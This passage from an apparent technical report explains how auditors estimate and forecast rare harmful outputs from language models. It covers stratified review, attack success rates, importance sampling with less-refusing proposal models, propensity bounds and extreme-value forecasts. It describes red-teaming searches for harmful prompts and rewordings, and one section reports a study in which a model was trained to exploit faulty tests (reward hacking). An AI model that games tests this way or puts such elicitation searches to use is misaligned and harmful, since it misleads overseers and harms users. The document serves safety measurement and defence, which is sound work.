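Fogliato and colleagues recommend dividing labels in proportion to group size, which never does worse than simple random sampling when the groups are large. Neyman allocation, which also gives more labels to groups predicted to vary more, sometimes did worse in their tests because those predictions were poor. On one data set, it gave too few labels to the images on which the classifier was most confident, although the results varied considerably. They advise using it only when the predictions are well calibrated, so that about 10% of items with a predicted probability of 10% turn out positive.

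That advice is sensible for accuracy, but an auditor of rare harms who follows it loses most of the benefit. In the 100,000-output example, proportional allocation reduces the standard error only from 0.086 to 0.084 points, while Neyman allocation reduces it to 0.056. Neyman allocation with a guaranteed minimum share for the lowest-risk group seems a better compromise.

### When the ranking is wrong

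If the ranking is unrelated to harm, both groups have a harm rate of 0.15%. The 239 reviews in the top group are then mostly wasted, but the standard error rises only to 0.091 points, compared with 0.086 for a simple random sample. Reviewing the whole top group and 1,000 others would be worse, with a standard error of 0.12 points.

The ranking can also become misleading when the developer trains the system against the classifier. Suppose the developer penalizes outputs that the classifier scores as risky, until none of the 1,000 highest-scoring outputs is harmful and all 150 harmful ones are in the rest. A review of only the top group would suggest that the developer had eliminated the problem. An auditor who still sampled 239 outputs from the top group and 1,761 from the rest would get an unbiased estimate, with a standard error of 0.092 percentage points and a 93% chance of finding at least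 one harmful output.

This protection depends on getting verdicts from a judge that doesn't share the classifier's blind spots. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that a judge can overstate the improvement from an update if it has the same biases as the signal used to develop that update.

Weighting cannot correct for outputs that had no chance of review. An auditor who skips the 50,000 lowest-scoring outputs has no evidence about half the population, whatever the classifier predicts. Reviewing even 300 of those outputs at random would help. If all 300 were clean, the rule of three would put that half's harm rate below 1% with about 95% confidence.

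### When one finding dominates

The overall estimate can still be unstable when reviewers sample the rest. If they review 1,761 of those outputs and the harm rate among them is 0.05%, they will find no harmful outputs in 41% of audits, one in 37% and two or more in 22%. If they also find 24 harmful outputs in the top group, the estimated overall harm rate is 0.10% with none found in the rest, 0.16% with one and 0.21% with two.

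The first of these results is the most misleading because the usual formula gives the clean group a standard error of zero. The 95% interval for the overall rate is then about 0.06% to 0.14%, which excludes the true rate.

Exact limits avoid this error. The auditor can allow each group an error probability of 2.5%, which gives upper limits of 14.6% for the top group and 0.21% for the rest. Weighted by group size, these combine to an overall limit of 0.35%. If reviewers find one harmful output in the rest, the overall limit rises to 0.46%. A simple random sample of 2,000 with three harmful outputs has a 95% upper limit of 0.39%. Neyman allocation gives a much smaller standard error in this example, but not a reliably lower upper limit.

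An audit of coding benchmarks shows how much can depend on one item. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) investigated whether models reproduce published solutions from memory. Their automatic scorer looks for exact lines of the published code, and they needed to know what share of real reproductions it detects. They had 84 responses from each of two models to check by hand.

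They reviewed every response that the scorer or a looser text match flagged, plus the 15 others that most resembled the published code. They then drew 20 at random from the remaining responses. The table shows the design for GPT-4.1.

| Group | Responses | Reviewed | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Looser match only | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Highest overlap among the others | 15 | 15 | 1 |
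| Remaining responses | 64 | 20 | 3.2 |

Two reviewers agreed that three of GPT-4.1's responses were real reproductions, and the scorer had detected one of them. Without weights, the scorer's detection rate is 1/3. Yang and colleagues report a weighted rate of 0.19, which matches 1/(1 + 1 + 3.2). One of the two reproductions the scorer missed therefore apparently came from the random draw, where it had a 31% chance of selection and so a weight of 3.2. If it had not been drawn, the estimate would have been 1/2.

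With only three reproductions, the 95% interval for the unweighted rate runs from 1% to 91%. For the other model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the scorer missed both reproductions, and both responses it flagged were false alarms. Yang and colleagues concluded that they had not validated the scorer and left their questions about reproduction unresolved. Reviewing the 44 GPT-4.1 responses that the random draw left out would have made weights unnecessary, but it might still have found too few reproductions to judge the scorer.

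## How can a deliberate search for failures estimate how common they are?

When random samples contain almost no failures, auditors often search for them deliberately. They write prompts meant to provoke harm, rewrite the ones that nearly worked, or alter the model until it misbehaves. Such a search can show that a failure is possible but not how common it is, because the auditors don't record how likely ordinary use is to lead to it. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, notes that critics make this point about research on misbehaving models, which leaves it unclear how common such behavior is "in the wild".

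Weighting by inclusion probability, which corrects for oversampling top-ranked outputs, can also correct for a search that oversamples failures. Those probabilities are available when a computer draws replies from a known distribution, but not when a person improvises prompts.

### Attack success rates

Red teams often summarize a search by its attack success rate, and readers compare these rates across models or attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparison requires valid measurement* why many of these comparisons are invalid. Studies usually report the share of harmful requests on which the attack worked, although "attack success rate" suggests the share of attempts that succeed. Studies also differ in how many tries each request gets.

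One study compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B. The first used 49 sampling settings, drew eight replies with each and sent the most promising of the 392 to the judge. The second added an optimized string of characters to the request and drew a single reply. The reported success rates were 89% for the first attack and 31% for the second. But if a request has a 1% chance of producing harm on each draw, 392 draws have a 98% chance of producing it at least once. The first attack could therefore have had the higher success rate without being any better on a single try.

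A prompt's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces harm on a single draw. Two systems can have the same average elicitation probability but very different success rates after repeated tries. Suppose one system always complies with 20 of 100 harmful requests and never with the other 80, while another complies with every request 20% of the time. With one try per request, both have a success rate of 20%. With 50 tries per request, the first stays at 20% and the second reaches almost 100%.

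Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in Llama 2. When they raised the temperature, a setting that makes replies more varied, the single-try success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The success rate over 49 tries rose, because more requests had a small chance of success. In another test, they sent 160 unaltered requests 50 times each at a high temperature and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of 17 published attacks had reached 88% on the same model with about 50 tries, though with a different judge.

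The attack success rate also depends on the choice of prompts. Those 160 requests were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues consider one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A model could answer many of these without breaking any rule and still get a high attack success rate.

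A judge can also make equally harmful systems appear different, even if it is equally accurate on both, because its detection and false-alarm rates can vary from one system to another. Suppose half of each system's replies are harmful, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. If it detects 76% of system A's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, A's measured rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for system B, B's measured rate is 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which two judges often mistook a safe behavior of Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

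### Counting ordinary samples

*BLOOM-WILT* makes the search more efficient by steering the replies. A language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The pipeline calculates these probabilities twice, once normally and once with instructions to show the unwanted behavior, and combines them:

score of a token = log(normal probability) + β × log(probability under the instructions).

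It then draws the next token according to these scores. At β = 0 the model behaves normally, and a larger β steers it more strongly.

The researchers counted how many ordinary replies they had to draw for the judge's highest score among them to match the average score of a steered reply. Across six combinations of model and behavior, the number ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5.

These counts measure the efficiency of the search. A count of 898 doesn't mean that the behavior occurs once in 898 replies, because the researchers matched an average score over 100 scenarios, and a few extreme replies can produce the same average as many mild ones. The size of the score increase doesn't show how common the behavior is either. For the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, steering raised the scores for political bias and for encouraging self-harm by similar amounts, 48 and 44 points out of 100,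 but matching the steered reply took 63 ordinary replies for political bias and 898 for self-harm.

Steering also favored some harmful replies over others. The high-scoring replies that ordinary sampling eventually found were no more likely under steering than earlier ordinary replies. An auditor could in principle correct for this by weighting the replies, because the pipeline calculates each token's probability with and without steering. However, the pipeline also bans tokens whose normal probability is below a set minimum, so replies that contain one never appear in the sample and weighting cannot account for them.

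### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means drawing from a distribution in which the event is common, then reweighting to recover its true probability. For a fixed prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the original model writes reply y, and let h(y) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. The elicitation probability is

P = sum of p(y) × h(y) over all possible replies.

Let q(y) be the probability that a modified model, called the proposal, writes the same reply. Multiplying and dividing by q(y) changes nothing, so

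P = sum of q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y).

This is the average of [p(y)/q(y)] × h(y) over replies drawn from the proposal. With n draws, the estimate is therefore

estimate = (1/n) × sum of p(y)/q(y) over the harmful draws.

Each reply y is weighted by p(y)/q(y), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. If the proposal writes a reply 3,000 times as often as the original model does, each appearance counts as 1/3,000. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can write every harmful reply that the original model can.

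Suppose 150 of 500 draws from the modified model are harmful, and those 150 have an average weight of 1/3,000. The estimated elicitation probability is 0.30 × 1/3,000 = 0.0001, or 0.01%. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 from the unmodified model would contain no harmful replies about 95% of the time.

If all 150 weights were equal, the standard error would be about 7% of the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need about two million draws to be that precise. But the weights are rarely equal. Suppose one of the 150 replies has a weight of 0.1, because the proposal is only ten times as likely to produce it as the original model is. That one reply raises the sum of the weights from 0.05 to 0.15, which triples the estimate from 0.01% to 0.03%.

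Long replies make such weights more likely, because a reply's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on each of 200 tokens, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000.

### Building and choosing the proposal

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make importance sampling practical for whole replies. They create the proposal by altering the original model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, so that it refuses less often. They can adjust the strength of the alteration, and they can also blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's or let the altered model write only the first few tokens before the original takes over. After the switch, the proposal and the original give every token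 the same probability, so the rest of the reply doesn't affect the weight.

A perfect proposal would write only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model. Its probabilities would be q(y) = p(y)/P, so every weight would equal P and a single draw would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing P, but it gives the researchers something to aim for. They generate trial replies under random settings, judge them and choose the setting with the lowest value of

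− average of [weight × h(y) × log q(y)].

This favors settings that often produce the harmful replies the original model would be most likely to write, over settings that produce mostly bizarre ones. The researchers choose one setting using a tenth of the prompts and then apply it to all of them. If the final draws are new, this choice doesn't bias the estimates the way tuning on a test does, because the weights correct for whichever proposal the auditor uses.

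Angell and colleagues tested the method on five open models with 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, none of them disguised as jailbreaks. They report estimates about as good as those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer draws. For example, 500 draws can be enough to estimate a probability of around 0.01%. This reduction is far smaller than the 4,000-fold reduction that equal weights would give in the example above. For sycophancy and made-up facts, the method was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size.

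The evidence is weaker for the rarest harms. Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with 10,000 ordinary draws per prompt and left out prompts whose draws contained no harm. At a true probability of 0.01%, 10,000 draws contain one harmful reply on average, and finding exactly one gives a 95% interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%. Leaving out these prompts also creates a winner's curse. A prompt with a true probability of 0.001% is included only if its draws contain at least one harmful reply, which makes its measured rate at least 0.01%. A correct weighted estimate would then look at least ten times too low.

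The method also needs access to the model's weights, which most outside auditors don't have.

### Harm that takes thousands of tries

The 10,000 ordinary draws showed how many prompts can eventually produce harm. The first column of figures below comes from one reply per prompt, in which the model always chose its most likely next token.

| Model | Prompts with a harmful reply, one try | Prompts with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 tries |
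|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The rate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 1.6% to 74% because many prompts can produce harmful replies, but too rarely to show up reliably in a single reply, not because the model became more harmful. The number of tries can also change which model looks safer. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to fewer prompts than Qwen2.5-7B when the sample was small, but to more after 1,000 tries.

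The automated judge also had 10,000 chances per prompt to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, 63% of completely safe prompts will appear to have produced harm. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that the judge is more accurate than that. If the false-alarm rate was the same for all of Olmo's replies, it can't have been much above one in 50,000. But the judge may make more mistakes on Llama's replies, so some of the 74% could still be false alarms.

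Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, write 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability was about one in eight million. It was 28% for a rewording that asked for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances.

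That rewording had the highest of 25 estimates, so luck may have inflated its estimate. Ordinary sampling generally confirmed the high estimates, but it can't realistically check a figure like one in eight million. An auditor can't assume that an estimate for one wording holds for another, and forecasting the risk from unseen prompts requires estimates for many prompts.

### Propensity bounds

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, searches for harmful prompts by training AI agents with reinforcement learning to write them. Schwettmann (2025), in *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, explains that this is difficult for rare behaviors because almost every prompt earns no reward, so the agents have little to learn from. Transluce therefore draws replies from a separate proposal model and uses them to calculate a lower bound on the tendency of the model being tested to show the behavior. The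 agents earn reward for raising this bound.

Transluce's profile on *3b1b Talent*, 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, describes a bound on how often and how strongly replies meet criteria written in ordinary language. Trained agents found realistic prompts that led open models to encourage self-harm.

A simplified version, in which a reply is either harmful or not, shows how such a bound can work. Suppose the proposal writes only harmful replies. The average of their weights is then the original model's total probability of writing any of the harmful replies that the proposal can write, which is at most P. An average of logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the average (Jensen's inequality), so

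log P ≥ average of log[p(y)/q(y)] over draws from the proposal.

For example, if half the weights are 1/1,000 and half are 1/100,000, their average is about 0.05%. The average of their logarithms gives a bound of 1/10,000, or 0.01%. This bound is lower than necessary but less sensitive to extreme weights. In the earlier example, one large weight among 150 tripled the estimate, but it would raise this bound by only about 4%. The bound is therefore a steadier reward for training.

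A lower bound can show that a model is unsafe but can't certify that it is safe. Suppose the search ends with a bound of one in a million. The model may produce harm once in a million replies, or it may do so half the time in ways that the proposal never sampled. A low bound may also reflect a weak search that more training might improve. If the bound is above the permitted rate, the auditor can reject the model, but should first recalculate the bound with new draws, because the agent searched for the prompts with the highest measured bounds.

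Schwettmann acknowledges that this kind of search does not show how likely the situations it finds are in real use. If a prompt appears in one in a million conversations and draws a harmful reply at least 20% of the time, it accounts for at least one harmful reply per five million conversations. Other prompts could add many more.

### Estimating without finding a failure

Wu and Hilton (2024), researchers at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, studied a simpler problem in which the prompts were random and the model's answer to each was fixed. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, they tried to estimate how often random text would make a small model choose a particular next token. They measured the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000, with about 4.3 billion random prompts, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536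 runs of the model.

Importance sampling searches for prompts that produce a given token, then reweights them to correct for the search. Activation extrapolation can give an estimate without finding any such prompt. Its main version splits the model's internal state on each random prompt into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. A sample of n prompts then gives n² artificial states, and the estimate is the share of these that produce the token. The method assumes the two parts are independent.

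Importance sampling was more accurate, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton point out that importance sampling works only if the search finds failures, so using it is at least as hard as finding a failure. For example, no one knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output of SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, but the probability of that output is easy to estimate by treating the function as random.

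Parulekar and Liu returned to the same test in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (July 2026). For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no prompt that worked, so it gave an estimate of zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

One method for estimating how often a model outputs a rare token breaks the event into stages. It estimates the chance of getting part of the way to the token, then the chance of getting further from there, and multiplies the results. If each of six stages has a 10% chance, the overall probability is one in a million, but the auditor only has to estimate a 10% chance at each stage. The method searches over the model's internal states instead of prompts, so its estimate depends on an assumption about how those states are distributed.

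The ranking of the methods depended on the cost of each kind of error. Wu and Hilton had scored estimates with the Itakura–Saito loss,

loss = P/estimate − ln(P/estimate) − 1.

The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low, 1.4 for one ten times too high, and infinite for an estimate of zero. By this measure, activation extrapolation beat the staged method because it erred on the high side. When Parulekar and Liu instead used the squared error of the logarithm, which penalizes both directions equally, the staged method did better on all three models. A safety auditor will usually prefer an estimate that errs high, but a method that overestimates on average doesn't provide an upper limit, because individual estimates can still be too low.

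These experiments used models with at most four layers and counted only a single token as the rare event. The rankings and error sizes may not carry over to harmful replies from large models.

### Logit path extrapolation

Another way to avoid drawing rare replies is to measure a series of less safe models and extend the trend. Logit path extrapolation starts with the original model and a version with weaker safeguards. Before choosing each token, it blends their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

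blended score = α × original score + (1 − α) × less safe score.

At α = 1, the blend is the original model. The auditor measures the harm rate at lower values of α, where harm is common, plots its logarithm against α, fits a straight line and extends it to α = 1. Suppose the rate is 10% at α = 0.5 and 1% at α = 0.7. The rate falls tenfold for every 0.2 increase in α, so the line predicts a rate of about 0.03% for the original model.

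In tests on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, this approach needed up to 30 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling and did better than importance sampling. The task was to distinguish prompts that produced harm at least once in 100,000 replies from prompts that never did. Success at this task doesn't establish that the probability estimates are accurate, because a method can rank prompts correctly and still get all their probabilities wrong.

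The straight line is an observed pattern and may not continue to α = 1. The prediction is also sensitive to chance. If the 1% in the example came from one harmful reply in 100, two more would raise the rate at that point to 3% and the prediction about 15-fold, to roughly 0.5%. Measuring at more values of α makes the line less sensitive to chance but can't show whether it bends beyond the last value measured. Importance sampling doesn't assume a straight line, but its weights can vary far more than the measured rates do.

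### Reward hacking during training

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tested importance sampling on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. Its researchers trained GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of code that exploits faulty tests. They saved copies during training and estimated how often each copy would exploit kinds of faults that were not in the training examples.

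The researchers trained a second copy of the model to exploit those faults. This copy served as the proposal and wrote the opening words of the reasoning, and the tested model continued from there. Each sample's weight was the probability of the opening under the tested model divided by its probability under the second copy. The researchers checked the estimates against ordinary sampling.

| Saved copy | Importance-sampling estimate | Rate in ordinary samples |
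|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 76 | 140% | 35% |
| 228 | 110% | 61% |

The first two estimates are about 100,000 times too low. The last two exceed 100%, which is impossible for a probability but can happen with a weighted average when a few weights are large.

The early estimates failed because the proposal produced the wrong kind of exploit, usually with reasoning that showed an intention to cheat from the start. The researchers read the reasoning behind 56 real exploits by copy 15 and found that 62.5% of them contained no words such as "exploit" or "bypass". In those cases, the model had reasoned normally and happened to write code that passed the faulty tests. By copy 44, only 16.7% of exploits lacked such words, and the estimates were much more accurate.

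Even so, the trend in the estimates from the first few copies perfectly separated six cases in which the exploit rate later rose above 10% from ten in which it didn't. But eight of those ten came from models trained on unrelated material, which makes the task much easier than predicting what one training run will do. EleutherAI's researchers also used supervised training on examples, so they don't know whether the result holds for reinforcement learning.

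### Failures the proposal misses

A proposal can miss most of the harm even when the formula is unbiased. Suppose a coding assistant leaks data in 0.01% of replies to a certain prompt. A tenth of the leaks are deliberate and the rest are careless mistakes. The modified model leaks deliberately in 30% of draws but carelessly in only one draw in a million. The weights are 1/30,000 for a deliberate leak and 90 for a careless one.

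With 500 draws, the auditor has only a one in 2,000 chance of seeing a careless leak. In nearly every audit, the estimate is therefore close to 0.001%, ten times too low. In the rare audit that does include a careless leak, that single leak raises the estimate to about 18%. These errors cancel out over many audits, but an auditor who runs only one will almost certainly report far too little harm. The auditor can't detect the problem from the usual standard error, because all the weights in the sample are small and equal.

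The other methods have related weaknesses. A propensity bound doesn't count harmful replies that its proposal never produces. Logit path extrapolation will capture the deliberate leaks but miss the careless ones if its less safe model leaks only deliberately. A search that finds nothing is reassuring only if the auditor knows how often such a search succeeds against unsafe systems, as Kaur's likelihood ratio requires.

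Drawing some complete replies from the original model gives partial protection. If the original model writes one reply in ten and the auditor calculates the weights for the combined sample, no weight can exceed 10. Angell and colleagues instead blend the models at each token. This keeps every reply possible, but if the original model has a 10% share, the largest possible weight is multiplied by ten with each token.

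The ordinary replies also form a random sample, but if 50 of the 500 replies are ordinary and all 50 are clean, they rule out only elicitation probabilities above about 6%. A 95% chance of finding a careless leak in the example would take about 33,000 ordinary replies, and importance sampling was supposed to avoid the need for so many.

An easier check uses failures found in other ways, such as through user complaints. For each failure, the auditor calculates how likely the original model is to write it and how likely the proposal is. If a known leak has a weight of 90, the proposal almost never produces it, and the auditor should build another proposal that produces it more often.

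## Can a small test forecast the worst cases in deployment?

An elicitation probability describes one prompt, but a widely used system receives millions that no auditor has tested. The worst of a million prompts will usually be worse than the worst of a thousand, even if both sets come from the same source, because the larger set is more likely to include rare prompts. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 50%. A test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of including such a prompt, while a million prompts will include about ten.

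Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one in n prompts reaches or exceeds. A set of n random prompts has about a 63% chance of including at least one at or above Q(n), so Q(n) is a reasonable forecast for the worst of n. The hard part is estimating Q(1,000,000) from a test of 1,000 prompts.

### Three kinds of risk

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to do this. They forecast three risks for n prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ:

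- **Worst-query risk** is the highest of the n elicitation probabilities.
- **Behavior frequency** is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%.
- **Aggregate risk** is the probability of at least one harmful reply if the system answers each prompt once, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Worst-query risk and aggregate risk can differ greatly. If 100,000 prompts each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the worst-query risk is 0.001% and no prompt comes near the 50% threshold, but the aggregate risk is 63%.

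### Extending a line

The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of prompts that score higher than ψ. The i-th highest score gets S = i/(m + 1).
4. Set S to 1/n and solve for the score, then convert it back to a probability:

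ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

The paper prints log n − b in this formula, which is a sign error.

Suppose the highest elicitation probability in a test of 1,000 prompts is one in 10,000, the tenth highest is one in a million, and the others fall on the line through these two. Then a ≈ −5.68 and b ≈ −19.52. For 100,000 prompts, log n is 11.51, so ψ ≈ −1.41 and the forecast for the highest elicitation probability is 1.7%. For a million prompts, it is 6.5%.

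The same line gives the behavior frequency. On that line, about one prompt in 2.6 million has at least a 10% chance of producing the behavior. To estimate aggregate risk, Jones and colleagues simulate a deployment. They take the probabilities for ordinary prompts from the test and those for the rarest prompts from the line.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. The largest of many independent values tends to follow one of three types of distribution. The upper tail of one type, the Gumbel, is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores are of this type, and suggest that future work check the fit for each forecast.

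### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues used 100,000 prompts asking for harmful information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A version of Claude trained to comply with all requests wrote the prompts. They split the prompts into separate test and deployment sets, used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, and repeated this for four models. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten test scores, with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

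| Risk | Average log error, fitted line | Average log error, log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of about 50) | 2.4 (about 250) |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 (about 6) | 3.7 (about 5,000) |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 (about 20) | 2.5 (about 300) |

For worst-query risk, 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. If the average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. This is a real improvement because underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, but a developer relying on the line would still often have expected too little risk.

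Larger tests improved the forecasts. Anthropic's paper summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86% of forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten. No experiment extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand prompts to a billion would require six.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the exact probability that the model would write one particular harmful sentence, rather than sampling replies. This takes little compute but ignores every other wording. In a smaller experiment, they drew 100 to 500 replies to each of 10,000 prompts and searched them for a telltale keyword. The average log error was 0.17, compared with 0.47 for assuming that no deployment prompt would be worse than the worst test prompt. In cases where no test prompt reached 50% but a deployment prompt did, 75% of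 the forecasts were above 50%.

### Forecasts without a fitted line

Angell and colleagues made forecasts for unseen prompts from their importance-sampling estimates. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 reworded harmful requests to a test set and the rest to a deployment set. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

P(the worst of n new prompts exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)^n.

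For example, if ten of about 2,300 test prompts exceed 10%, the worst of 100 new prompts has a 35% chance of doing so. The forecasts closely matched the results in the deployment set.

The paper's introduction credits extreme value theory with accurate predictions of both average and worst-case harm. However, according to its appendix, the analysis doesn't rely on the theory's limiting distributions. The published results cover only the worst case, and an ordinary random sample is enough to predict average harm without the theory.

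Without a fitted line, this method can't forecast anything worse than the worst test prompt. If none of the 2,300 test prompts exceeds 10%, it forecasts that no new prompt will, however many there are. Yet by the rule of three, up to 0.13% of prompts could exceed 10%, and at that rate the worst of 1,000 new prompts would have a 73% chance of doing so.

The split also made forecasting easier than it would be in a real deployment. If Angell and colleagues split the rewordings individually, as their description suggests, rewordings of almost every request appeared in both sets, so the results don't show whether the forecasts hold for new requests.

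### When deployment differs from the test

Both methods assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and ordinary checks may not reveal a violation. If two in every million prompts go from harmless to always causing harm, averages barely change, but a million deployment prompts have an 86% chance of including at least one of them. More generally, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) prove in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that two distributions can be nearly identical by standard overall measures and still have very different worst cases.

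They also tested the assumption with a game in which a language model must keep a password secret. When the test contained only the mildest type of attack and the deployment contained stronger types, the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid the ambiguity by defining their own source of prompts, a fixed procedure that turns random numbers into text. They estimate the probability of rare behavior, such as extremely long replies, in stages instead of extrapolating from a fitted line. The results varied substantially depending on which model's vocabulary supplied the text, so Eshra and colleagues recommend using the probabilities to compare models, not to estimate how common the behavior is in deployment.

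The test must also reach far enough into the tail for the line to be straight. With only ten points, the fit is noisy, and the highest point is especially uncertain. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the worst could plausibly be anywhere from a one-in-300 prompt to a one-in-20,000 prompt, but the method always treats it as one in 1,001. Using more points reduces this noise but adds less extreme prompts, which may follow a different line.

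On real prompts, forecasts can be too low or too high. Schwarzer and Niekum measured the probability that a model's reply to a WildChat prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. From very small tests of 44 prompts, the median forecast was too low for all eleven models, by a factor of 5 to 246 at the deployment size where each model's forecast was furthest off. With 5,000 test prompts and 50,000 in deployment, the average forecast was too high for four of five measures, including a similar one based on offensive words. An auditor therefore can't fix the method by always adjusting its forecasts in the same direction.

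A new kind of failure is worse, because the test shows no sign of it. The earlier test of 1,000 prompts gave a forecast of 1.7%. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 asks the assistant to read an obscure file format, and reading it makes the assistant leak data half the time. The test will almost certainly include no such prompt, and its ten highest scores will still form a neat line. But a deployment of 100,000 prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one, and if it does, the worst-query risk is at least 50%.

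New tools can introduce failures of this kind. Williams and colleagues point out that replaying old conversations, however many, may not trigger failures that depend on a model's new abilities.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. They fine-tuned a small model in the password game so that its highest risks would fall on the line, which reduced the squared forecast error for new passwords by a factor of about 60. But they tested only the kinds of attack used in training, so the method doesn't protect against kinds that nobody anticipated.

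### Luck among the ten highest scores

When auditors estimate elicitation probabilities from sampled replies, the ten highest estimates are subject to the winner's curse. Suppose 1,000 prompts all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the auditor draws 100 replies to each. The ten highest estimates would typically be one of 6%, two of 5% and seven of 4%. Extending a line through these points gives a forecast of 13% for the worst of 100,000 prompts, although the true probability is 1%.

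Fresh replies to the same ten prompts remove the inflation, but another 100 per prompt would be too few, because about four of the ten prompts would have no harmful replies and the score ψ isn't defined for a rate of zero. With 10,000 per prompt, all ten estimates would be close to 1%, and the forecast would fall to about 2%. That takes 100,000 more replies, as many as the original test.

The sampled-reply experiment by Jones and colleagues could not have revealed this problem. They estimated the test and deployment probabilities from the same number of replies, so luck inflated the highest values in both.

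If prompts really differ, the first round may also miss some of the worst ones. In a navigation task, Schwarzer and Niekum found that testing each layout once identified only about 16% of the truly riskiest layouts, while testing each one 32 times identified 68%. An auditor should therefore retest more than the top ten prompts.

Another option is shrinkage, as in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026), which fits a beta-binomial model to the counts of harmful replies. Fitting a curve to the estimated rates instead works less well. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025), which forecasts success over many attempts, shows such a fit giving too much weight to the lowest rates. Either way, the forecast depends on the curve being right in the far tail, where there is little data to check it.

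### Users and systems that search

Jones and colleagues studied attackers who draw every prompt independently from the same distribution, regardless of earlier replies. A real attacker who gets a partial answer will build on it, so the next prompt comes from a different distribution.

Even a crude search for risky rewordings greatly increases the harm found. Angell and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and, for each one, picked the riskiest of 25 rewordings by estimated risk. They drew 100 replies to each original and each chosen rewording from Llama-3.1-8B. At least one reply was harmful for 11% of the original requests and 61% of the chosen rewordings.

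Aggregate risk is also calculated for one reply per prompt, but an attacker can send the same prompt repeatedly. At an elicitation probability of 1.7%, 100 tries have an 82% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. A best-of-100 system can have the same effect if its proxy score favors harmful replies.

An auditor can forecast the results of a search if the search method is fixed. Jones and colleagues forecast which of two models, used to write attack prompts, would find the more dangerous prompt with the same budget. Their forecasts were right in 63% of 223 settings, and in 79% of the settings where the two results differed by a factor of more than 100. For a best-of-N system, the auditor can also forecast from the elicitation probabilities of the returned outputs. Both kinds of forecast stop being valid when the attacker changes tactics or the developer changes the system.
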